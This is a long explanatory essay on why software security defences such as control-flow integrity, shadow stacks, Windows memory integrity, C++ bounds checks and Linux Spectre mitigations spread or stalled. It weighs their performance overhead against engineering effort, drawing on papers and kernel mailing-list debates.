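The Linux figure did not rise over the years Houy and Bartel studied, and most of the protected files belonged to the kernel. Yet all of these systems used non-executable memory and position-independent programs throughout. GrapheneOS, a version of Android for people who want extra security, used CFI at about the same rate as Google or a lower one, although Houy and Bartel had expected it to use CFI more.

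These percentages are approximate. The tool counts programs with no indirect calls as unprotected, even though they have nothing to check. In a test, it also missed 37% of the protected files on Android 9 but none on Android 13, which would make the growth on Android look somewhat faster than it was. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between Android and Linux.

Attackers often target browsers, and browser developers have also struggled with CFI. Chrome on Linux uses two of the seven kinds of CFI check that Clang offers. Firefox uses none, although Mozilla has been looking for a way to add them for more than ten years. Both facts come from a second paper by Houy and Bartel (2024), *Lessons Learned and Challenges of Deploying Control Flow Integrity in Complex Software*, in which they also measured how much work it takes to protect a large program.

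### The work of protecting old code

The program was the Java virtual machine (JVM), which runs software written in Java and is itself written mainly in C and C++. Houy and Bartel compiled it with Clang's checks and ran it until it crashed. They then traced the crash to a source file, exempted that file from the checks and started again. One crash came from the part of the JVM that translates Java instructions into machine code. That part calls its functions through a pointer of the wrong type, much like the server with close_log.

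The researchers exempted 41 of 3,955 files. Each exempted file took an average of three and a half 15-minute builds and two and a half two-hour debugging sessions, or nearly six hours. That comes to 241 hours, about six weeks of full-time work. The 41 files were only 1% of the total but contained 13.4% of the code. The researchers counted the JVM as working once it had started and completed a set of benchmarks, but a company would want much more testing before giving it to customers.

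The finished JVM was 11.5% slower on average and 34% larger. The slowdown is uncertain, because six of the seven kinds of check seemed to make the JVM 5–25% faster when used alone, which extra checks are unlikely to do by themselves. Clang's CFI needs link-time optimization, in which the compiler optimizes the whole program together at the end of the build, and this can make a program faster. Burow and colleagues therefore used it on their unprotected programs too. If Houy and Bartel's unprotected JVM was built without it, the checks themselves slow the JVM by more than 11.5%.

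Much of the search for crashes can be automated. *CFIGHTER* (Houy, Kreyssig and Bartel, 2025) describes a tool that builds a project with Clang's checks and runs its tests. When a check stops a test, the tool exempts the function the program was trying to call. If the test still fails, it exempts the calling function and then whole source files, stopping as soon as the test passes.

They tried it on four collections of Linux command-line tools. Three passed all their tests with every check on. In the fourth, util-linux, the checks stopped 48 of 234 tests. In two hours and 16 minutes, the tool repaired 46 of these with narrow exemptions that left 89% of the indirect jumps protected. Switching CFI off for the whole library behind most of the crashes would have left 84% protected.

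The tool can find a false positive only if a test reaches it, and util-linux's tests run 49% of its lines. A mismatch in the untested lines could crash the program on a user's machine. Turning on CFI therefore remains risky for developers who are held responsible for such crashes, even when the tool has done most of the work of preparing the code.

### Shadow stacks in hardware

Shadow stacks need no list of permitted destinations, which makes them easier to add than checks on indirect calls. Their main problem used to be speed. Burow and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which software versions added 3–14% to running time. In 2016 Intel announced processor support for shadow stacks, called Control-flow Enforcement Technology. With it, the processor's ordinary call and return instructions maintain the shadow stack in memory that other normal instructions can't change.

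Intel's technology also checks indirect jumps. The compiler marks every permitted destination, and the processor stops the program if an indirect jump lands anywhere else. The check is loose because any indirect jump may go to any marked destination. The server with close_log would therefore keep working, as it does under Control Flow Guard, but attackers could use many more destinations than under Clang's type check.

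Depuydt and colleagues measured overheads of 0.99% and 0.40% for the hardware shadow stack on two sets of benchmarks. Microsoft added support for it to its tools in 2019, and Windows also has a version for the kernel. On Linux, as of late 2024, a user needed a recent Intel or AMD processor, kernel version 6.6 or later, and a program compiled for shadow stacks. Even then, the shadow stack was off by default despite its overhead of less than 1%, and someone had to change a setting for the program to turn it on.

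### Windows memory integrity

Microsoft had a similar compatibility problem with drivers, the programs that let an operating system control devices such as webcams and graphics cards. Many drivers run inside the kernel, so an attacker who takes over one may control the whole machine. Memory integrity, a feature of Windows 10 and 11, makes this harder by checking kernel code before it runs. The processor's virtualization features isolate this check from the kernel, so an attacker who has broken into the kernel can't simply turn the check off.

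Some older drivers are incompatible with memory integrity, for instance because they request memory that is both writable and executable. If the feature were on, Windows would not load these drivers, and the devices that need them might stop working. Microsoft's *Why do incompatible drivers prevent using Memory integrity?* explains that Windows leaves the feature off in this case so that the drivers can load. A single incompatible driver, such as one for an old webcam, can therefore leave the whole computer without this protection.

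The owner can do little about it. Microsoft suggests looking for an updated driver from the manufacturer and advises against deleting drivers just to get memory integrity back. A manufacturer that no longer sells the webcam has little reason to write a new driver, and if it doesn't, the owner goes without the protection.

Microsoft limited the trouble by starting with new installations. According to *Memory integrity and VBS enablement*, its guide for administrators, the feature is on by default after a clean installation of Windows 11 if the computer has compatible drivers, a suitable processor, at least 8 GB of memory and a solid-state drive of at least 64 GB. On Windows 10, it was on by default only after a clean installation of S mode, a restricted edition. Owners of other computers can opt in, and anyone can turn the feature off. *Enable or Disable Core Isolation Memory Integrity in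 Windows 11*, a guide on a Windows users' forum, said Microsoft would extend the protection across eligible devices from October 2026.

Overhead matters more to people who play games. Microsoft acknowledges that memory integrity and a related virtualization feature may reduce performance on some gaming computers. In October 2022 it told gamers that they could turn both off while playing and back on afterwards, but warned that the computer may be vulnerable in the meantime (quoted in TechRadar). Microsoft thus kept the default for everyone and let people who notice the slowdown turn the features off. Some of them will probably forget to turn the features back on.

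### Why adoption differed

Engineering effort explains most of the difference in CFI use between Android and Linux. Both could use the same checks from the same compiler, with roughly the same overhead. Google builds Android with Clang and could change the compiler's CFI to stop it crashing Android's programs. Linux distributions package thousands of programs written by other people, and largely leave CFI to each program's developers. Many of those developers use GCC, and they would have to rebuild it to use its version of CFI, which the standard build doesn't include.

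The distributions accepted a similar overhead for position-independent programs, but maintainers could build all but a few programs that way. With Clang's CFI, someone who knows the program has to decide whether each mismatch is harmless, and the ignore list needs review whenever the code changes.

Run-time overhead still decided some cases. Clang's developers removed their software shadow stack for 64-bit x86 processors because an attacker could change a return address in the brief moment between the check and the return, and closing that gap would have slowed returns too much. They kept the version for ARM processors, which don't have the problem, and Android uses it. Link-time optimization also needs much more memory and processor time during each build, which burdens developers even if their users never notice a slowdown.

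Microsoft reduced the engineering effort by accepting weaker protection. Control Flow Guard lets through many jumps that Clang would stop, which is why Trail of Bits could turn it on for osquery in 15 minutes. A stricter check would have protected osquery better if the engineers had got it to work.

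## Bounds checking in C++

In the early 1960s Tony Hoare designed a version of the programming language ALGOL 60 for Elliott Brothers, a small British computer manufacturer. Programs written in it compared every array position with both ends of the array before using it, which is known as a bounds check. A program that tried to read the twentieth number in an array of 16 would stop with an error message. Many years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch the checks off and make finished programs faster. Hoare recalled in his 1980 Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, that they unanimously urged the company not to provide one because they already knew how often such errors happened in real use.

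Hoare gives no figure for the slowdown, but it was probably noticeable on the machines of that period. The customers ran these programs themselves, so the same people who waited longer for results would have relied on wrong ones without the checks.

In 1980, Hoare noted with "fear and horror" that language designers and users had still not learned the importance of bounds checking. C did not have these checks, and C++ inherited its approach. For decades, many C++ programmers assumed that bounds checks would make finished programs too slow. When Google turned them on in the C++ code behind its services, the average slowdown was 0.30%.

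### One array access

Suppose a C++ program keeps 1,000 prices in a vector, the language's standard resizable array, and reads the price at position i. Positions count from 0, so the valid ones run from 0 to 999. A bounds check adds a comparison and a conditional jump before the read:

```
if (i >= prices.size()) stop the program
read prices[i]
```

One comparison checks both ends of the array. The program treats i as a number that can't be negative, so −1 becomes a very large positive number and fails the test too. The processor predicts which way the jump will go and continues before the comparison finishes. In a correct program, the prediction is almost always right.

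Compilers can remove many of these checks. If a loop adds up the prices and stops at the vector's own size, the compiler can prove that every access is in range and leave the checks out. If the loop adds up the first M prices and M comes from a user, the compiler can sometimes replace up to 1,000 checks with a single test, before the loop starts, of whether M is at most 1,000. *Intel MPX Explained* (Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues, 2017) describes both techniques for simple loops. Neither helps when the program reads each position from a file, because the compiler can't predict what the file will contain.

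### Why C and C++ went without

When a C program passes an array to a function, the function receives only the address of the first element, so a bounds check would have no length to compare the position with. SoftBound therefore keeps a separate record of every pointer's bounds, and it slowed programs by 67%.

A C++ vector stores its own length, so checking an index against it requires no extra data. But the C++ standard left the result of `prices[i]` undefined when `i` is out of range, and libraries usually read whatever was at that address. Programmers who wanted a check had to opt in at each access by writing `prices.at(i)` instead. This design follows the principle that Sutter, who reports on the work of the C++ standards committee, sums up as "you don't pay for what you don't use".

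In *Memory Safe C/C++* (2013), the computer scientist John Regehr asked why developers weren't using the available protection if memory corruption was so expensive. He offered four possible explanations. The slowdown from protection might cost more than the bugs. It might cost less, but people act as if it costs more because they feel it immediately, while a breach comes later. The tools might not be ready, perhaps because they crash or raise false alarms. Or developers might be sticking with unsafe code out of inertia, since it was good enough 40 years earlier.

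Regehr thought that 30 years of research was enough and proposed that a large Linux distribution such as Ubuntu turn on the best available protection by default. Owners of small machines and companies whose servers ran demanding work could opt out. Regehr expected that a large group of users would attract research into reducing the overhead, and that progress would then be rapid.

A commenter who was lead author on "SoK: Eternal War in Memory" replied under the post that no "best available" solution existed yet. Tools that tracked every pointer and also caught the use of freed memory made programs take two to four times as long to run. Other commenters disagreed about much weaker measures. One wrote that nobody who needed performance would try Microsoft's bounds-checked standard library twice. Another said that a bounds-checking option in the compiler Clang usually slowed programs by just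 a few percent. Milo, a researcher who had worked on the problem for years, had heard people reject any slowdown above 1%.

Regehr agreed with a commenter that a standard library with bounds checks on by default was "probably a very good idea in the short run", though it wouldn't help C code or C++ code that used plain arrays. Regehr was also starting to agree with Milo's guess that complete protection might be worthwhile only with hardware support.

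### Intel's bounds-checking hardware

In 2013, Intel announced Memory Protection Extensions (MPX), a processor feature meant to add bounds checks to existing C and C++ programs when developers recompiled them. MPX reached customers in late 2015. It gave the processor four new registers, each holding the lowest and highest address a pointer could use, and new instructions that compared a pointer with those limits.

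Oleksenko and colleagues found that each comparison usually took a single processor cycle, but looking up the right limits took much longer. The four registers hold limits for only four pointers, so a program has to keep the rest in tables in memory. Fetching one pair of limits takes about three moves between registers, three shifts and two reads from memory. The comparisons also shared one part of the processor, so some that could have run in parallel had to wait.

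MPX slowed programs down by about 50% on average and by a factor of four in the worst case, and it about doubled their memory use. AddressSanitizer, a debugging tool that needs no special hardware, was about as fast as MPX with Intel's compiler and faster than MPX with GCC.

Between 8% and 13% of the test programs also needed substantial changes to run correctly with MPX. Some failed because they followed an old C habit of declaring a one-element array at the end of a record and then setting aside room for more. By default, MPX limited the array to its declared size and stopped the program at the second element. Programs with several threads could have a worse problem, because the processor read a pointer and its limits in separate steps. If another thread changed both in between, MPX could stop a correct program or miss a real error.

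The protection depended on the settings. When Oleksenko and colleagues ran 64 attacks against programs compiled with GCC, 41 still worked with the default settings and none worked with the right ones.

Intel engineer Dave Hansen (2019) wrote to Linux's developers in *x86: start the MPX removal process* that MPX had not been widely adopted and was not worth maintaining. GCC had already dropped it, so anyone who wanted to use it could have done so for only a short period. Larabel (2020) reported in *Gutting Out Intel MPX Support To Be Finished Up* that Linux's developers expected to remove the rest of MPX support in version 5.6.

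MPX could have failed because of its overhead or because it broke so many programs. It certainly didn't confirm Milo's guess about hardware. The checks that did spread run on ordinary processors, and their overhead stays low mainly because they protect much less.

### Google's rollout

These checks are in libc++, the LLVM compiler project's version of the C++ standard library. They cover vectors and other standard types that already store the information a check needs. For example, they stop a program that reads past the end of a vector or takes the value from an empty "optional" (a container that may hold one value). Developers choose how many checks to turn on. For most projects, LLVM's documentation recommends a "fast" mode, which includes only security-critical checks that take a short, fixed time.

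Apple did much of the work to make the checks fast, and Google turned them on in Chrome in 2022. Google then tried to extend them to its servers, which was a much bigger job. The company has around a billion lines of C++ code and around 100,000 production services, according to *Safety at Scale* (Yasuda, 2025), a talk by one of the Google engineers involved.

A failed bounds check means that the program has broken the library's rules, unlike a false positive in control-flow integrity. But the error may have done no visible harm for years, because reading one element too far often returns a value that the program never uses. Once the check is on, the same error stops the service every time. Yasuda lists this and the overhead as the two concerns that the team had to address for the people running those services.

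The team therefore turned the checks on in stages, as Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes. It first turned them on only in tests, where crashes wouldn't affect anyone outside the company, and fixed hundreds of previously unnoticed bugs. It then left them on in pre-production systems while developers adapted and the team measured performance. Finally, it turned them on for a small set of live services and expanded to the whole infrastructure over several months, watching for crashes and slowdowns. Search, Gmail, Drive, YouTube and Maps now use the checks.

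The checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs in all. Yasuda estimates that each of the three stages exposed on the order of 1,000, so the tests probably missed many bugs. A company that turned the checks on everywhere as soon as its tests passed would have found those bugs through outages.

The average overhead across Google's services was 0.30%, which would mean 30 extra machines for the imaginary fleet of 10,000. Google's fleet is far larger, and the company says the rollout needed "a substantial commitment of computing resources".

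*Practical Security in Production*, an ACM Queue article by Dionne, Rebert and colleagues (2025), reports in a passage that Sutter quotes that only five services opted out of bounds checking entirely, because of concerns about reliability or performance. Developers can also skip the check for a single access, and Google's code does so in just seven places. The security team made all seven changes itself, to recover speed in code that was correct but hard for the compiler to analyse.

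As with Fedora's exemptions for single packages, a service with one slow loop could keep the checks everywhere else.

### Why the checks turned out cheap

Google's engineers had expected a much larger overhead. Chandler Carruth, who works on compilers there, wrote in a November 2024 blog post cited by Yasuda, "We thought that bounds checking would be too expensive for production deployment."

Several things had reduced the overhead by the time Google measured it. Yasuda mentions Apple's efficient implementation and improvements to LLVM's compiler. Much of the compiler work came from people who used it for languages with compulsory bounds checks, so they had a reason to make it better at removing unnecessary ones. Their work also benefited C++ programmers.

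Yasuda says that profile-guided optimization also made a big difference to the overhead. Developers run a program on typical work, record which parts run most often, and use that record to compile it again. The compiler can then concentrate on optimizing the busiest loops, and it can move the instructions for a failed check, which almost never run, away from the code that runs constantly. This keeps the busy code compact, so the processor can fetch it faster. Google says the overhead is minimal even without this technique but gives no separate figure. A company that doesn't use it should probably expect an overhead somewhat above 0.30%.

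A reader on the social network Mastodon suggested that the figure might be small only because Google's code was slow for other reasons. A program that spends its time waiting for data can run extra instructions without visibly slowing down. Carruth answered that the figure covers Google's entire main production fleet, and that a small share of very busy services accounts for most of the fleet's work. Whole teams at Google do nothing but remove small inefficiencies from those services. The reader accepted this. It is a good answer because Google would have had to buy more servers to make up for a slowdown, so it had every reason to notice one.

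The belief that bounds checks were slow had probably helped to keep them slow, because C++ programmers left them off and people who worked on C++ compilers and libraries then had little reason to speed them up. The rollout gave them a reason. While monitoring performance, Google's engineers found and removed an unnecessary check, which reduced the overhead from 0.35% to 0.30%, and they shared the fix with everyone who uses libc++. Regehr had predicted this sort of improvement in 2013, though for a far more ambitious kind of protection.

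The sceptics may still have been right about the compilers of their time. Nobody seems to have measured these checks across a large company's services in 2013, and the commenter who complained about Microsoft's library may have used its debug version, which checks much more. But a few trials on real services would have settled the question sooner than decades of argument did.

### Fewer crashes

Google gained reliability as well as security. After the rollout, the rate of segmentation faults, which are crashes caused by a program touching memory it isn't allowed to use, fell by 30% across its production systems. Google attributes the drop to developers finding and fixing bugs during the rollout. Other changes may have contributed, since this is a before-and-after comparison, but the company's graph shows the drop around the time it turned the checks on.

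The checks also made bugs easier to find. An out-of-range write may damage some unrelated value, and an unchecked program may then fail much later in a different place. The checks stop the program at the line containing the bad write. Google's developers fixed several bugs that had been in the code for more than a decade, and the company expects the checks to prevent 1,000 to 2,000 bugs each year.

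The checks disrupted one exercise by Google's red team, the employees who attack its systems to test them, and would have prevented an earlier exercise.

These benefits changed the trade-off that Regehr had described, in which the slowdown is immediate and the avoided breach comes later, if at all. Crashes and long debugging sessions happen every week and directly affect the teams that run the services. A manager who doubted that anyone would attack a particular service could still want fewer crashes. Google hasn't published what the extra servers cost or how much engineering time the checks save, so it isn't clear whether reliability alone would have justified the expense.

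### What the checks miss

Google could do all this because it writes most of its own code, chooses its compiler and owns the servers. It could rebuild every service with the new library and fix whatever broke. The team that wanted the checks could also look at any service's crashes. Router makers that pass around old compiled programs can't do this, nor can a distribution that packages other people's software without knowing it well.

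The checks also leave a lot of code unprotected. A function that receives a plain pointer has no length to check an index against, and Google's code declares pointers in around 10 million places. Google is trying to replace these with types that carry a length. This is hard to automate because a program often creates an array in one file and uses it in another, so a tool has to trace the connection through the whole codebase.

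Bounds checks don't catch the use of freed memory either, because comparing a position with a vector's length doesn't show whether the program has already deleted the vector. By Google's count, out-of-range accesses made up 40% of the memory corruption flaws that attackers were known to have used between 2014 and 2023. Yasuda says that the overhead of run-time protection against the use of freed memory has fallen a lot but is still several times that of bounds checking.

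Google has therefore put some of its effort into compiler warnings. Programmers mark functions whose result depends on one of their inputs staying in memory, and the compiler rejects code that obviously deletes the input too early. Developers fixed around 1,000 existing errors before the company made these warnings compulsory. The team estimates that the warnings would have prevented about 17% of the uses of freed memory that Google detected in production. The share is small, but the warnings don't slow the running program, and they catch mistakes at compile time, before they can crash a live service.

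### The C++26 standard

Developers outside Google and Apple can turn on similar checks. All three major C++ standard libraries already had them, but Dargo (2026), in *C++26*, points out that they differed, so code relying on one library's checks wouldn't necessarily get the same protection from another's. Varlamov and Dionne (2025), in *Standard library hardening*, proposed a common set based on experience with libc++, and the standards committee added it to C++26, the next version of the standard.

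The common set uses contracts, a new C++ feature for stating conditions that must hold when a program runs. A setting called "observe" reports a broken contract and lets the program continue. Under that setting, a bounds check would report an attack but not stop it. Sutter (2025) notes in *Trip report* that the committee fixed this in November 2025, so that the library's checks don't use "observe".

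Contracts then delayed the standard. The committee finished its technical work in March 2026, but the first international approval ballot failed, mainly because several countries' standards bodies objected to contracts. *C++26 is done (again)!* (Sutter, 2026) reports that the committee revised the document in November 2026, kept contracts in it and planned a second ballot. So a dispute about a different feature delayed a measure that nearly all of Google's services had adopted.

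In August 2026, the three main compilers each had a different option for turning on the checks, and their makers were still completing the feature (C++ Stories, 2026). Simply recompiling C++ programs as C++26 was therefore not yet quite enough to make them safer, although Sutter has said that it will be.

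## Spectre defences in Linux

Bounds checks slow programs very little, partly because the processor doesn't wait for them. It predicts that the position is valid and reads the array before the check finishes. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that exploit such early reads to steal data such as passwords and encryption keys. The flaws were in processors already in use, so Linux's developers had to work around them in software. They turned on defences that slowed some servers by up to 20%, and have since made many of them faster, narrower in scope or optional.

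### How a wrong prediction leaks a secret

A processor can run hundreds of instructions in the time it takes to fetch one value from main memory. To avoid waiting, it predicts what the program will do next and starts doing it, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back. As Oracle explains on its blog, the program still produces the right answer, but the discarded work can leave data in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used values.

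An attacker can detect what is in the cache by timing. Suppose a program takes a position from an attacker, checks it against the length of an array, reads the byte at that position, and uses the byte to choose one of 256 entries in a table. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sends valid positions many times, so the processor starts predicting that the check will pass.
2. The attacker sends a position far beyond the end of the array, where the program keeps a password.
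3. The processor predicts that the check will pass, reads a byte of the password, say 83, and loads entry 83 of the table into the cache. The comparison then finishes, and the processor discards both reads.
4. The attacker times a read of each table entry. Entry 83 arrives much sooner than the rest because it is already in the cache, so the byte must be 83.

The attacker can repeat this for every byte of the password. The attack is easiest when the attacker's code runs inside the victim program, as a web page's JavaScript runs inside a browser. The program's bounds check is correct, so its programmer has no ordinary bug to fix.

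The second variant of Spectre uses indirect jumps, whose destinations the processor predicts from earlier jumps. An attacker can fill the predictor with misleading history, so that the victim briefly runs code the attacker chose and leaves a trace in the cache.

In a Meltdown attack, the attacker's own program tries to read a byte of the kernel's memory, with no need for a wrong prediction. The processor blocks the read, but affected models first kept working with the byte for long enough to load a table entry. *Transient-Execution Attacks* likewise distinguishes work that a processor starts on a guess from work that it continues even though it will have to discard it. Because the kernel can access all of a machine's memory, an ordinary user could read any of it, according to Red Hat's *Meltdown & Spectre*.

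### The first defences

Linux's defence against Meltdown removes most of the kernel's memory from the map of addresses that a program uses, so the program has no address from which to read that memory. But the processor has to switch maps whenever a program calls the kernel, for example to read a file, and switch back afterwards. *AnyCall* (2022) notes that this can add a lot of overhead to each call, and that such delays matter more now that storage devices are so fast.

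Kernel developers defended against the second variant of Spectre by replacing indirect jumps with a construction called a retpoline. Intel's *Retpoline* describes how a retpoline reaches the same destination through a return instruction, because processors predict returns with a separate mechanism that is harder for an attacker to manipulate. A new processor instruction, IBPB, also let the kernel clear the indirect jump predictor when it switched between programs that don't trust each other.

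Red Hat's *Speculative Execution Exploit Performance Impacts* gives the slowdown for several kinds of work on Intel servers, first in January 2018 and again after retpolines had replaced a slower defence:

| Work | January 2018 | With retpolines |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction databases, computing spread over many machines | 8–19% | 4–8% |
| Data analysis, Java programs | 3–7% | 2–5% |
| Heavy computing on one machine | 2–5% | 1–2% |

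Programs that bypass the kernel and access network hardware directly slowed by less than 1%. *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications* (Simakov, Innus and colleagues, 2018) measured a performance loss of 2–3% for scientific supercomputer programs running on one machine and 5–11% for those spread over several. A few functions lost as much as 74%.

Red Hat turned all of these defences on by default and gave administrators switches to turn them off. In January 2018 they slowed the worst-affected workloads by as much as 19%. According to the 2013 survey of memory defences, measures that slow programs by more than about 10% tend not to spread. Fedora's committee had argued for two years about a much smaller slowdown from position-independent programs. Red Hat probably accepted the larger one because anyone could read how Meltdown worked and most servers had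 the flaw, whereas position-independent programs protect against bugs that an attacker may not find. There was also no alternative with a smaller slowdown.

Some of the overhead soon fell. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports that the separate memory maps hardly slowed processors with a feature called PCID, which lets them keep recently used addresses when they switch maps. It also reports that stopping speculation altogether slowed programs enormously, so this was not a practical solution.

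### Two threads on one core

The first defences didn't cover attacks between threads on the same core. Many processors use simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which Intel calls hyper-threading, to run two threads on one core at the same time. The threads share a predictor, so one can cause wrong predictions for the other. Clearing the predictor between programs doesn't help, because both threads are running at once.

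Intel offered a processor setting called STIBP that, according to its documentation, stopped one thread from controlling the other's predictions. In September 2018 Jiri Kosina, a developer at the Linux company SUSE, wrote a patch that kept STIBP on all the time on vulnerable processors with SMT in use (Kosina (2018), *x86/speculation*). The patch went into the development version of Linux 4.20. Corbet (2018) reports in *Taming STIBP* that it also went into updates for four older kernel series. These stable updates are supposed to contain only safe fixes, and many people install them without reading what is in them.

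Programs then slowed down far more than anyone had announced. Phoronix, a website that benchmarks Linux, was the first to draw attention to the problem. Naked Security reported a performance loss of 30–50% on a top Intel desktop processor, depending on the application. Over the previous year, most users had expected a loss of a few percent.

On 18 November, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux's development, complained in *STIBP by default.. Revert?* (2018) that nobody had mentioned how bad the slowdown was. He wrote that when some work loses 50% of its speed, people need to ask whether the protection is worth it. (If that is a loss of throughput, a server fleet already at capacity would have to double in size.) He wanted a default that "doesn't kill performance", with a single warning, and an option for "crazy people" who preferred the slowdown to a theoretical risk.

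Kosina replied the same day that the patch's effect had been hard to measure because benchmarks gave noisy, inconclusive results. He had written the patch because Intel had offered no code or guidance on the problem for about a year. Simply removing the patch would leave worried users with no option except turning SMT off, which might slow some work even more.

Others already knew about part of the slowdown. Tim Chen, an Intel engineer who was working on a narrower version, repeated a figure from its description that showed a Perl-based test losing 21% of its throughput, an overhead of about 27%. Arjan van de Ven, also of Intel, said that both Intel and AMD advised against enabling STIBP by default. AMD had published that advice, but Kosina pointed out that Intel's document from May 2018 contained no such warning. Van de Ven answered that Intel was already adding one.

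Intel's description suggested that the STIBP setting would only separate the two threads' branch predictions. Gleixner (2018), in *x86/speculation*, inferred from the large slowdown that it turned the branch predictor off more or less completely.

The stable series dropped the patch within days. Slashdot's *Two Linux Kernels Revert Performance-Killing Spectre Patches* dates the first two reversals to 23 November, and another series followed. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains those series, cited "major slowdowns" in *Revert "x86/speculation*. Linux 4.18 kept the patch because its developers had already stopped updating that series.

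A set of 28 patches then replaced the old default in Linux 4.20 before its release. STIBP now applied only to programs that requested it or ran in a seccomp sandbox, which limits the system calls a program can make. Other programs regained the speed they had lost. Phoronix, which tested the new code, lists Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSH and Docker among the software that uses or can use seccomp sandboxes.

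The developers also changed how they approve defences. Molnar, one of the maintainers responsible for this part of the kernel, called the episode an oversight and said that any patch turning on a mitigation would now have to include performance measurements (Molnar 2018). This rule lets developers see a slowdown before release, but it sets no limit on how large the slowdown can be.

### Who needed the default

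Torvalds's second reason for leaving STIBP off was that people who really care about security had already disabled SMT, so there was no reason to slow everyone else down. Disabling SMT does close the gap, because two threads can then no longer run on the same core at once.

Kosina pointed out that the patch did nothing on machines with SMT off, or for people who had deliberately switched off the defences against Spectre's second variant. The default therefore mattered only to people who had made neither choice, most of whom had probably never heard of either option. Experts' choices for their own machines are little evidence of what is best for someone who will keep the default. A warning in the kernel's log would have made little difference, because few ordinary users read it.

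Torvalds made a better argument, about risk, in a later message that Kosina quotes. He asked whether anyone had seen realistic attacks on "normal human users", and said that browser developers should deal with malicious JavaScript. Kosina had seen demonstrations of one browser tab reading another's private data, but not with the tabs running on two threads of the same core. If such an attack is very unlikely, preventing it isn't worth a 50% slowdown, even for people who never think about it. Nobody in the discussion had an estimate of how likely it was.

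Linux had already made a similar choice that summer about L1TF, another processor flaw. L1TF let one virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others, read the data of whatever was running on the other thread of its core. The Linux kernel documentation's *L1TF* says that full defences exist but are off by default because they can reduce performance. Kosina objected that the comparison was weak because L1TF mattered mainly to people who needed strict separation between virtual machines, while STIBP separated ordinary programs.

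The new default was a reasonable response to both sides' concerns. Browsers constantly run untrusted code, and their developers had already put much of it in sandboxes. Users who had not chosen a setting got protection where an attack was most plausible.

### Dropping the sandboxes

That compromise was also temporary. In November 2020 Andrea Arcangeli of Red Hat proposed limiting STIBP, and a defence against a related flaw, to programs that explicitly enabled them. Arcangeli (2020) called STIBP "window dressing" because researchers had by then found flaws called MDS, which let one thread read data from the other thread on its core even with STIBP on. Only turning SMT off stopped this completely, and STIBP has no purpose once SMT is off.

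The patch's description also shows that the sandbox rule achieved little in practice. The main tools for running containers, which package a program with everything it needs, already opted out of it. OpenJDK, the standard free version of Java, needed the second defence most, but it didn't use the sandbox and its developers had declined to ask for protection.

When a virtual machine turned on these protections, the host computer had to do slow extra work every time it took control back. According to Arcangeli, most public clouds other than Google's had avoided this delay by hiding the whole control from their customers. That also hid IBPB, the instruction for clearing the predictor, which would not have caused the delay. The default was meant to make sandboxes safer, but because of how these cloud companies reacted, it left many virtual machines less safe. Google's cloud offered its customers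 more protection and ran slower as a result.

Linux adopted the proposal in version 5.16. Kees Cook, who submitted it, wrote in *Merge tag 'seccomp-v5.16-rc1'* that system owners had had enough time to adjust their own programs. But in October 2022 Cascardo, a Canonical engineer, refused to rush the change into Ubuntu's long-term releases because nobody had checked whether two of Ubuntu's own tools needed to request protection. A Whonix contributor wrote in *spectre / meltdown mitigation defaults changed* that the privacy-focused system would keep the strictest setting for the second defence and accept the lost performance.

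Slowdowns also differ between processors. AMD preferred STIBP to be always on for some of its models, according to Phoronix's *AMD Adding STIBP "Always-On Preferred Mode" To Linux*. Any single default would have been wrong for some machines.

### Later flaws and the off switch

Researchers kept finding new flaws. In 2022 a team at ETH Zurich described Retbleed, an attack that makes processors mispredict where return instructions lead. It undermined retpolines, one of the main defences of 2018, because they depend on those instructions. According to Wikipedia's *Retbleed*, the researchers found that fixing the flaw slowed Linux by up to 14% on affected AMD processors and up to 39% on affected Intel ones.

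*Downfall* (Moghimi, 2023) showed that Gather, an Intel processor instruction that speeds up reading values scattered around memory, could leak data from other programs on the same core. Intel issued a fix and said that some work might slow by up to 50%. Phoronix measured performance drops of up to 39% (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's Downfall Mitigations Drop Performance Up to 39%, Tests Show*). Intel also included a way to turn the fix off. Moghimi advised against this even for programs that never use Gather, because processors use the same internal storage for routine jobs such as copying memory.

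These figures are worst cases on older processors, and newer hardware has greatly reduced the slowdown from the earlier defences. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, compared generations of processors and found that built-in fixes had cut the overhead of kernel-heavy work by a factor of ten, while the overhead for JavaScript stayed about the same. Owners could therefore avoid much of the slowdown by buying new machines, but this does little for people who keep their computers for a decade.

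A Linux administrator can also disable all of these defences at once by starting the machine with `mitigations=off`. Benchmarkers use this setting to measure the defences' combined overhead, as Larabel (2022) did for an older Intel server processor in *Retbleed Impact, Overall CPU Security Mitigation Cost For Intel Xeon E3 v5*. In 2023 developers discussed letting people build a kernel with all the defences off from the start. Hansen, the Intel engineer who had written to Linux's developers about removing MPX, preferred a single option for this to a separate option for each flaw.

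A single switch is easy to use, but it can remove protection that the owner still needs. The alternative was to learn about more than a dozen flaws, such as TAA and SRBDS, and decide whether to defend against each. Few administrators could do that well, and they would have to do it again after every new discovery.

More complete protection would be slower still. *Comprehensive Kernel Safety in the Spectre Era* (2024) tests a way of rewriting the kernel so that speculation can't take it outside safe memory. Programs that mostly compute slowed by less than 5%, but those that use the kernel heavily slowed by a factor of three to ten. Linux doesn't guarantee that kind of safety, and its documentation, in *The Linux Kernel threat model*, describes workarounds for processor flaws as best-effort measures.

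### Choosing by type of attacker

In July 2025 Torvalds accepted a better set of controls for Linux 6.17, which the Linux kernel's *History log* (2025) describes as much friendlier than choosing defences one by one. An administrator now says which attackers matter, and the kernel picks the defences. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* lists five kinds of attack:

| Attack | Default protection | When an administrator might turn it off |
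|---|---|---|
| A program reads the kernel's data | on | nobody runs untrusted programs |
| A program reads another program's data | on | nobody runs untrusted programs |
| A virtual machine reads its host's data | on where Linux can host virtual machines | no untrusted virtual machines |
| A virtual machine reads another's data | on where Linux can host virtual machines | no untrusted virtual machines, or only one |
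| A thread reads data from the other thread on its core | partial | other software keeps untrusted work off shared cores |

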